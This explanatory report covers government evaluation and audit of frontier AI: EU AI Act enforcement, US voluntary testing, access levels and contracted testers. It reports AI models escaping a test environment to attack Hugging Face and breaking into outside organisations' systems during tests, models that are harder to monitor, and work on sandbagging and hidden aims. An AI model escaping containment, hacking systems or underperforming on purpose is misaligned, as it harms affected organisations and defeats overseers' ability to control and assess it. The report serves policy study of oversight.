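# Government evaluation and audit of frontier AI, and whether regulators can keep up

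## What it means to evaluate or audit a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. The same general-purpose model can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long pieces of work on a computer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the frontier as any general-purpose model or system that trails the best available by a year or less across a wide range of capability tests. They prefer to measure capability rather than computing power or research spending because it bears more directly on risk. Under this definition, a model that hasn't changed leaves the frontier once it falls more than a year behind the best.

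Governments, developers and a few specialist organisations examine frontier models to see whether they might help someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon, and whether they behave in harmful ways that nobody intended. The terms for this work are still not settled, and some of the disagreement about who should do it arises because people use the same word for different jobs.

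### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, and it ends in a judgment.

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and an evaluator wants to know whether it would help with a cyberattack. The evaluator sets up a simulated company network, gives the model the tools an intruder would use, runs a hundred attempts and counts how many reach the target machine. That count depends on the version of the model, the tools, the time allowed and whether safeguards were on.

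Suppose also that the developer has published a safety policy in which it promises to run such a test before every release and to add safeguards if the success rate exceeds a set threshold. To check whether the company kept that promise, an auditor asks for the test logs, the record of who approved the release and interviews with the staff involved. The company can pass this audit even if its model breaks into the network nine times in ten, as long as it followed the policy, and it can fail for skipping the test even if the model turns out, by luck, to be harmless.

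An audit often includes evaluations, since an auditor who doubts the developer's score may want to run the test again. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a combination of verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true (how much computing power went into training, for example), and evaluation, which they apply to companies as well as models. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, use "audit" more broadly to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring. The narrower senses are more useful for judging what governments do, because a government can test a model thoroughly without learning how its developer decides what to release. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist.

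### The steps of an audit and its objects

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in high-risk industries. They divided auditing into three steps: developing the method and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging that evidence and writing the report.

Stein and colleagues use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, as their worked example. Developing the method means choosing or writing tasks whose scores are relevant to the audit's purpose, and turning them into a software package. If the subject is biological weapons, this takes biologists as well as engineers. Collecting the evidence means running the model through the tasks, which can take substantial engineering because someone has to format the data and make the testing software work with the model. In the judging step, the auditor reads the scores, decides whether they call for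 more tests or corrective measures, and writes the report. They do not count what happens afterwards, such as publication or a penalty, as part of the audit itself.

Different bodies can carry out different steps. In American civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Stein and colleagues link this difference to what they call criticality, which covers how badly outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to check a company's claims. Where these are high, the state tends to do more of the work itself. The study did not measure whether the regimes work well.

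Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit relies mostly on documents and covers how the company identifies risks, where it has set its thresholds, who is responsible for what, and what it would do in an emergency. A security audit examines the digital and physical defences that keep outsiders away from the company's software and data. Much of it concerns the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A model audit examines behaviour. It can use benchmarks, which are cheap, or adversarial testing, in which experts try to make the model misbehave, which costs more. It can also study how the model affects the people and institutions that use it. In the example above, the cyberattack test examines the model and the check on the safety policy examines governance.

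Outside scrutiny of these objects has been very uneven. Brundage and colleagues found that third-party work concentrated on technical systems, often on the model alone, and gave comparatively little attention to risk governance or safety culture. They think this leads to wrong conclusions. A model can pass every test and still do harm if someone steals it, or if the company uses it internally without releasing it. A regime that tests products before release would not catch the second case.

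### Levels of access

An evaluator's findings depend on how much access the developer allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes levels of access using terms from security and software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the system inputs of their own and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, which lets the evaluator inspect the weights and the intermediate values the model computes as it runs, and fine-tune the model (train it further).

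The same paper adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company developed and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation, and internal test findings. An auditor checking a safety policy mostly needs this kind of access and might never query the model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes two weaknesses of black-box testing on a released product. The product's guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, and query limits can leave the evaluator with too few results for statistical significance. If the model refuses to write an exploit, for example, the evaluator learns that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could write the exploit for an attacker who got round the safeguard.

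Developers can remove much of this difficulty by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, and switching off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. They can also show the evaluator the chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers, which helps to distinguish a refusal or poor effort from a lack of ability.

The access levels are not defined consistently. The 2024 paper places fine-tuning under white-box access, while the 2026 classification lists unfiltered fine-tuning as grey-box. A claim of "grey-box access" therefore means little unless the evaluator lists what the developer provided. This ambiguity doesn't affect most evaluators, because Brundage and colleagues found that the majority had only black-box access, usually the same access as an ordinary user. A small number of collaborations with government institutes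 also included access to chains of thought and internal documents.

### Who does the testing, and on whose terms

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, against providers of general-purpose models. The Act allows the Office to demand documents and access to a model, and to fine a provider that refuses.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has no power to demand access to a model or to stop a release. Still, Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart identified safety issues that the developers then addressed.

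That counterpart is CAISSI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to reach "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns.

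The centre has changed its name twice, which makes the literature confusing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The present name follows an executive order of late September 2026 that, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order leaves the legal definition of the technology unchanged for now.

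CAISI's access depends on agreements with five companies. It announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and, as MeriTalk reported, later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that these three agreements cover testing before and after release, and that developers may provide models with safeguards reduced or removed. Providing such models would meet the main objection to black-box testing, but it may be voluntary.

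Federal evaluation of frontier models in the United States has so far been voluntary for developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not see what participating companies had agreed to.

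A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release. It has gone to committee and is not law. Some states have acted before Congress. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois has introduced annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

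Private evaluators work only with developers' consent. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. It has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in deception by models, including whether a model hides its aims or does badly in a test on purpose. Such evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

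### The dispute

Put simply, a government can pay for expertise it lacks and order a company to produce its records. But the company built the model, knows far more about it than any outsider, and can change it faster than a legislature can act.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) draws a contrast with car safety, where a government agency is in charge. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. A crash test result stays valid as long as the manufacturer keeps building the same car, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. The power to order a test is therefore less useful to a regulator that cannot repeat the test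 quickly.

One answer is for the state to run the tests and judge the results itself, hiring or contracting the people it needs. Stein and colleagues come close to this for the most sensitive work. They would involve public bodies directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, and leave black-box tests and most governance and security audits to a private market under public oversight. Gottheimer's practical reason for a public role is that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

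Another answer is for the government to set the goals and license private auditors, which the literature calls independent verification organisations, to check developers against them. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar scheme, in which private auditors do the work under public oversight. They argue that most governments have trouble building and keeping the necessary expertise, and that auditing outside the state keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. They reject a purely private system because they think somebody has to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that already test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work first-hand but would also stand to gain from the proposal.

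The remaining position is to keep arrangements voluntary, so that developers decide whom to admit and on what terms. The British and American institutes already work this way, and the commitments that AI company leaders signed at the White House in September 2026, covering internal evaluations, external audits and oversight by company boards, extend the same approach. This approach needs no statute, and a company may well show more to a tester who cannot fine it. But a developer with something to hide can decline. Brundage and colleagues found participation concentrated among a few developers, and warn that selective participation puts companies that undergo scrutiny at a disadvantage to those that avoid it.

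## Why enforcement power favours governments

In the spring of 2026, the European Commission could do little if a developer refused a test, so what its officials could learn about a model depended on which company had built it. The EU AI Act had imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the law. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the situation in May. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had met with the Commission four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had set off that year's debate about AI and cybersecurity, but the meetings had not led to access.

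### What only a state can do

If a developer refuses to give a private evaluator its test logs, the evaluator can withdraw or, if the contract allows it, complain in public. A regulator with statutory powers can treat the refusal itself as an offence.

A government also controls entry to its market. A developer can replace an auditor it dislikes, but it cannot avoid the EU's regulators without giving up sales there. The EU AI Act's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company may still keep a model out of Europe after weighing the cost of complying against the sales it would lose. The threat of losing access therefore works for a market the size of the EU but would work much less well for a small country acting alone.

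Governments can also fine a company for giving false answers. Most audits rely on documents supplied by the company being audited, and a private auditor who receives a misleading one can do little beyond issuing an unfavourable report. The threat of a fine changes behaviour inside the company before any official reads its reply. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq advises providers to put their answers through thorough internal review before sending them, because of the possible penalties.

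Governments' last advantage is access to classified information. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, an evaluator has to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that secret. Intelligence agencies also know methods of attacking computer networks that are not public. A company without clearance to read this information cannot write good tests for the dangers it covers.

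This last argument supports state control over who does the testing, but it doesn't show that civil servants have to do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory already have the secure facilities and technical staff for such work, and that their sponsoring agreements restrict work for others. A legislature can also compel developers to submit to private auditors, as Illinois has done. The case for the state does show that someone with public authority has to back the tester if testing is to be compulsory.

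A government body can also have some of these advantages without the others. The EU AI Office has legal power over developers, but knowledge about weapons sits mostly with national governments. The US government has that knowledge but has chosen not to compel developers.

### The powers in the EU AI Act

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems. Article 53 sets duties for providers of general-purpose models generally, covering technical documentation, copyright and a published summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could slip out of human control or contribute to large-scale harm such as a chemical attack. Their providers have to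 assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The Office's powers escalate in steps, which the earlier example can illustrate. The developer promised to run a simulated cyberattack before each release and to add safeguards if the model succeeded too often.

Under Article 91, the Office can request from the company the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to judge compliance, which could include the logs of the cyberattack test. According to Mondaq, the Office has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

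If the logs don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model directly, on its own or with outside experts, and requires the provider to give access. The Office could then repeat the cyberattack test and compare its own count with the company's. This step lets the Office do more than review paperwork, but it also takes the most skill.

If the repeated test shows that the model breaks into the network far more often than the company reported, the Commission can use Article 93 to require corrective measures, such as stronger safeguards. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it taken off the market.

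Article 101 provides for fines where the provider broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the ceiling as the higher of two amounts:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% × worldwide annual turnover

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 5% of turnover. Below a turnover of €500 million, where the two amounts are equal, the maximum is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. The Commission can fine less, depending on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

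Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and notes that the percentage is higher in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms (6%), and in its data protection regulation (4%). Unlike the other accounts, Lawfare puts the ceiling for refusing information or access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Mondaq applies the full 3% or €15 million to those refusals and places the smaller figures in Article 99(5), which covers misleading answers to national authorities about AI systems. Mondaq is probably right, because it explains where the smaller figures come from. A company with a turnover of €30 billion would risk €900 million for refusing to answer under Mondaq's reading and €300 million under Lawfare's.

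### The first requests for information

The Commission gained these powers around the time two AI companies disclosed incidents it could ask about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

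The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) places that post on the last weekend of the month.

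The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright.

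A smaller number of companies, including developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions concern governance and security, as the previous section uses those terms, and a company can answer all of them without giving officials access to a model.

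Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may matter legally. Mondaq says that under the Act's procedure for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if its reply is misleading, and only a request by formal decision has more force. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the August letters, in which a company that ignores the first request receives a second and can be fined if it ignores that too. But Stan and Mondaq describe refusal as punishable in itself. If Euractiv's account is correct, the Office began with the mildest measure available to it.

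The companies did reply, and the Commission asked more questions. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), though unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* place the approach in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) dates the replies to 24 November.

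On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Some outlets had described the matter as an investigation since October, but by early December the Commission had publicly used only its mildest enforcement power. There was no report of a compulsory evaluation or a market restriction, and the Commission had fined nobody.

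The Commission may have to establish that the Act covers these cases before it can go further. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were disputing this by mid-October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* sets out the objection that the Act governs models on the market, while these models were still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

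That answer gives the Commission a case against OpenAI, but it means the law applies only after containment has failed, when the harm may already have happened. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This reading would let the Office look at how a company prepares its tests, which is more useful for preventing the next escape. No court has yet ruled on either reading.

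### The voluntary American route

The United States asks developers for access to their models but does not require it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, under June's Executive Order 14409 a small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the threshold to become a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers to share covered models with it for up to 30 days. "Trusted partners", including operators of critical infrastructure, get access next.

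The order rules out licensing, so the government cannot enforce the 30 days as a waiting period. If the NSA finds something alarming on day 29, the order gives it no way to stop the release on day 31.

In the White House accord of September 2026, company leaders also made promises about governance, which the June order does not cover. But the accord is voluntary too, so it sets no fine for a company that drops its external auditor and places no obligations on companies that didn't sign.

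Defenders of voluntary testing can point to its speed. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework was ordered in June and that agencies finished it by the beginning of August. In the EU, the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years after the Act was adopted. Defenders can also argue that compulsory rules would slow American companies down against foreign competitors. Trump has made American dominance in AI a central policy aim, and he accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

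One argument for voluntary testing is that a company may show more to a tester that cannot fine it. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos by May 2026, when the Commission was still in talks about it, but neither body could compel access at the time. Both relied on Anthropic's goodwill, and Anthropic extended it to the one with a record of testing models. This suggests that a technical reputation helps a tester get access, but it is little evidence of whether legal powers would have made access harder to get.

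Each additional body with access to a dangerous model also adds a place from which somebody could steal or misuse it. When journalists asked the Commission in May how it would protect such access, its spokesperson gave no specifics. Under a voluntary system, the developer can turn away a tester whose security it doubts.

Virkkunen said that hard global competition creates a clear danger that companies will release products they haven't tested enough, according to the news agency AWP. If she is right, companies will be most tempted to skip a voluntary test when a rival is about to release something better. An enforceable duty removes some of that temptation, because each company knows that its rivals have to meet it too.

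Compulsory powers don't make a government's judgment reliable either. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. It proposes that the research centres mentioned above assess the standards, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. The criticism would be stronger if the tests became compulsory, because a mistaken finding could then keep a product off the market.

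### What a fine is worth

Economists who study law enforcement compare the gain from breaking a rule with the penalty a company can expect on average:

expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

The formula assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome, and "detection" has to cover everything up to the fine. If the Office notices half of all breaches and can prove one in five of those, the probability is 10%. Applied to the Act's maximum fines, the formula gives these results:

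| Company | Maximum fine | Expected at 5% detection | Expected at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover of €30 billion | €900 million | €45 million | €450 million |
| Turnover of €300 million | €15 million | €0.75 million | €7.5 million |

A company with a turnover of €30 billion takes in about €82 million a day. If it faces a 5% chance of a €900 million fine, the expected penalty is €45 million, or roughly 13 hours of sales. At a 50% chance, the expected penalty is €450 million, or about five and a half days of sales. Suppose that skipping a round of safety tests lets this company release a model earlier and earn an extra €100 million. The breach is profitable on average if the chance of the full fine is 5%, but not if it is above about 11%.

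Some breaches are much easier to detect than others. When a company ignores a request for information or denies access to a model, detection is almost certain, so the company has to reckon with the whole €900 million. Anybody can also see whether a provider has published a summary of its training data, which may be why so many of the August letters concerned that duty. The Office, in Brussels, will find it much harder to tell whether a developer ran its cyberattack test properly or left an awkward result out of its reply. The Act's penalties therefore deter open defiance but do little to deter a plausible false answer, unless the Office has people who can tell that the answer is false.

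The summer's incidents give some idea of how much the Office can see. OpenAI and Anthropic did report to it, but Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If a developer misses an incident, it won't appear in any document the Office can demand.

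Several civil society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others make the same complaint about the law as a whole in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including computing power figures and evaluation results.

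The Office has taken some steps that should raise the odds of detecting breaches. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable, because an employee can reveal a breach that no outside test would find. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. The invitation is sensible, and suggests that the Office is still working out how to do them.

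The formula leaves out the market restriction, which could cost more than any fine. If a fifth of the larger company's sales came from the EU, three months off the market would cost it €1.5 billion in turnover. That threat is also much weaker if the Office cannot tell which models deserve it, and a restriction based on weak evidence would invite a court challenge. Penalties also work less well on accidents than on deliberate breaches. A fine can make a developer isolate its tests more carefully, but it cannot deter an escape that nobody at the company foresaw.

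For the larger company, raising detection from 5% to 50% multiplies the expected penalty by ten, to €450 million. To reach the same expected penalty at 5% detection, the EU would have to raise the maximum fine to €9 billion, which is 30% of turnover and five times the percentage in the Digital Services Act. A legislature is unlikely to set a fine that high, so an AI Office that wants its fines to matter would gain more from better testers than from a higher maximum.

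## Whether governments can buy the technical work

A regulator that needs better testers can contract the work out instead of hiring them. Defence ministries usually get their aircraft this way. They specify what they want, pay a manufacturer to build it and decide whether to accept delivery. A public body could likewise choose which dangers of frontier AI it wants examined, pay specialists to build and run the tests, and keep the decision about the model for itself. It would then have to compete with AI companies' salaries only for the few people who draw up the contracts and read the results.

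Scale AI, an American company that builds tests of AI models, makes this case in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). It wants agencies to name the risks, outside evaluators to build and run the tests, and developers to give access to their models under agreements. The agencies would then interpret the findings and warn those who have to prepare, such as power grid operators. Scale says this needs no new law or agency. The arrangement would bring Scale business, but governments on both sides of the Atlantic already buy some of their technical work this way.

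### Outside experts under EU law

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can use outside experts to evaluate a model if the company's documents have failed to settle whether it complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. A contractor working for the Commission could therefore see far more than private evaluators usually negotiate.

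The Commission can find these experts through an open call, from which it may draw up a standing list, or through ordinary procurement. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto. As far as the public knows, the Commission has not yet used these rules.

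The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. An alert lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate the model. A third of the members can also have the panel ask the Office to request information from a developer, but the Office may refuse.

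The panel is better suited to advising and raising alarms than to running tests. The European Commission says most members work in academia and serve in a personal capacity. The panel pays rapporteurs for specific tasks. A special meeting on the summer's loss-of-control incidents took place on 9 October, more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The selection rules require at least one expert from every member state and allow no more than three from any country, so the Commission could not choose on expertise alone.

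For regular technical work, the AI Office went to the market. It opened a tender in the spring of 2025, which *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* values at €9.08 million. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
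- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI

The sixth lot buys software and cloud support for testing models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools.

For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how harm could occur and the threshold at which a model becomes worrying. They then build new tests that only the Commission can see, and adapt public ones. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. When the Office asks, they run more complex evaluations, such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do.

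FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The group also has three subcontractors. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) states that the work will last three years and that FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group and its partners, including the Dutch research organisation TNO, won the sociotechnical work, and their project runs to the end of 2028.

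The budget is small for what it covers. The CBRN lot is worth about €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year shared among six organisations. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, that pays for four people.

The UK AI Security Institute has its own testers but also buys technical work. Contracts Finder (2025), a British government register, lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. The stated purpose was to "massively increase" the number of tests the institute could run. Because contractors add to a staff that already knows how to test models, the institute's experience is weak evidence of whether a body without such staff could rely on contractors.

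### A chemistry test made with a contractor

The US testing centre now called CAISSI signed a research agreement with Scale in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale published the resulting benchmark, DualChem, at least 19 months later, after the centre was renamed in late September 2026.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions on tasks such as designing molecules and carrying out a synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, but these questions are "dual-use", meaning the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

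Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the 600 questions. Models generally got about half of them right, and the best got about 67%. The models' judgments of how serious a question was differed considerably from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected more refusals for questions with high risk and low benefit, but found no such pattern.

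The result on refusals is useful as it stands, because it shows that a model can recognize a danger and proceed anyway. The accuracy score is harder to use. Scale wanted to learn how much a novice gains from a model, which requires a comparison, such as novices working with a search engine. Someone also has to know whether the 400 questions the best model answered include the steps where people trying to make a weapon get stuck. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, as the previous section explained, so interpreting the score is itself technical work.

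Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, accepts that the government has to analyse the results and make the decisions. The test questions stay private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This secrecy makes the test more reliable, but it also makes the scores hard for outsiders to check, so the centre is the obvious body to check them.

Scale also sells to the companies whose models it tests. It says it has worked with the leading model builders since 2023. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. A buyer that cannot repeat a test has to trust that Scale did not adjust the score, though none of this shows that it did.

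### Which work to buy

DualChem is a set of questions with a scoring rule, which is about the easiest kind of evaluation to hand over. Stein and colleagues looked at how other industries decide what to delegate. Eight of their nine cases are American:

- the certification of civil aircraft
- the approval of medical software
- the authorisation of radio-frequency devices
- the audit of public companies' annual reports
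- the monitoring of risk in financial securities
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, at government contractors and in the power grid (three cases)

The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

They used these cases to derive three steps for deciding who should do an audit. The first is to ask whether the audit is critical, in the sense introduced earlier. If so, the auditor's independence matters most. If not, the second step is to ask who already has the staff, skill and access, or could acquire them most cheaply. Many audits and little secret information tend to favour private firms. The third step is to match the audit to a type of auditor: a public body, an outsider appointed by the government, an outsider selected by the company, or the company's own staff.

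Applied to frontier AI, these steps give the following division:

| Work | Reason | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audits | Established methods, mostly documents | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Most security audits | Established methods in other industries | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Black-box benchmarks | Largely automated, little sensitive information | Private evaluators under public oversight |
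| Grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks | Few standards, rare skills, sensitive findings | Public bodies or experts they appoint |

The last row matters most for whether governments can buy the technical work. Stein and colleagues accept either civil servants or government-appointed outside experts for the critical tests, and suggest teams that combine officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Article 92 fits this model because the Commission chooses the expert.

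The first step is the weak point, because nobody knows how critical frontier AI is. Stein and colleagues rated each industry from one to three on up to seven factors, including the components of criticality as well as market concentration and public attention. They used rough proxies, such as the length of technical standards for how uncertain a risk is and salaries for how rare a skill is. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. They gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, from just above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could use the same method to justify leaving nearly everything to private firms.

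### How many people the state would still need

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many auditing staff a public body would need. They scaled the number in each comparison industry to the American generative AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation for $135 billion, roughly the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion.

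| Comparison industry | Public auditing staff | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $135 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 6,750–10,800 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 3,240–4,860 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 540–1,080 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 1,350–2,160 |

The estimate for a $25 billion industry is under 30 people when it is based on radio devices, accounting and financial securities, where private parties do more of the work. Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of people. They call the figures a first, simplistic estimate and warn that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

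The nuclear row shows how sensitive the method is to errors in industry revenue. If the scaling is proportional, 40 people become 2,000 only because the industry they oversee has revenue of about $0.5 billion. A small error in that figure would change the result by hundreds of people.

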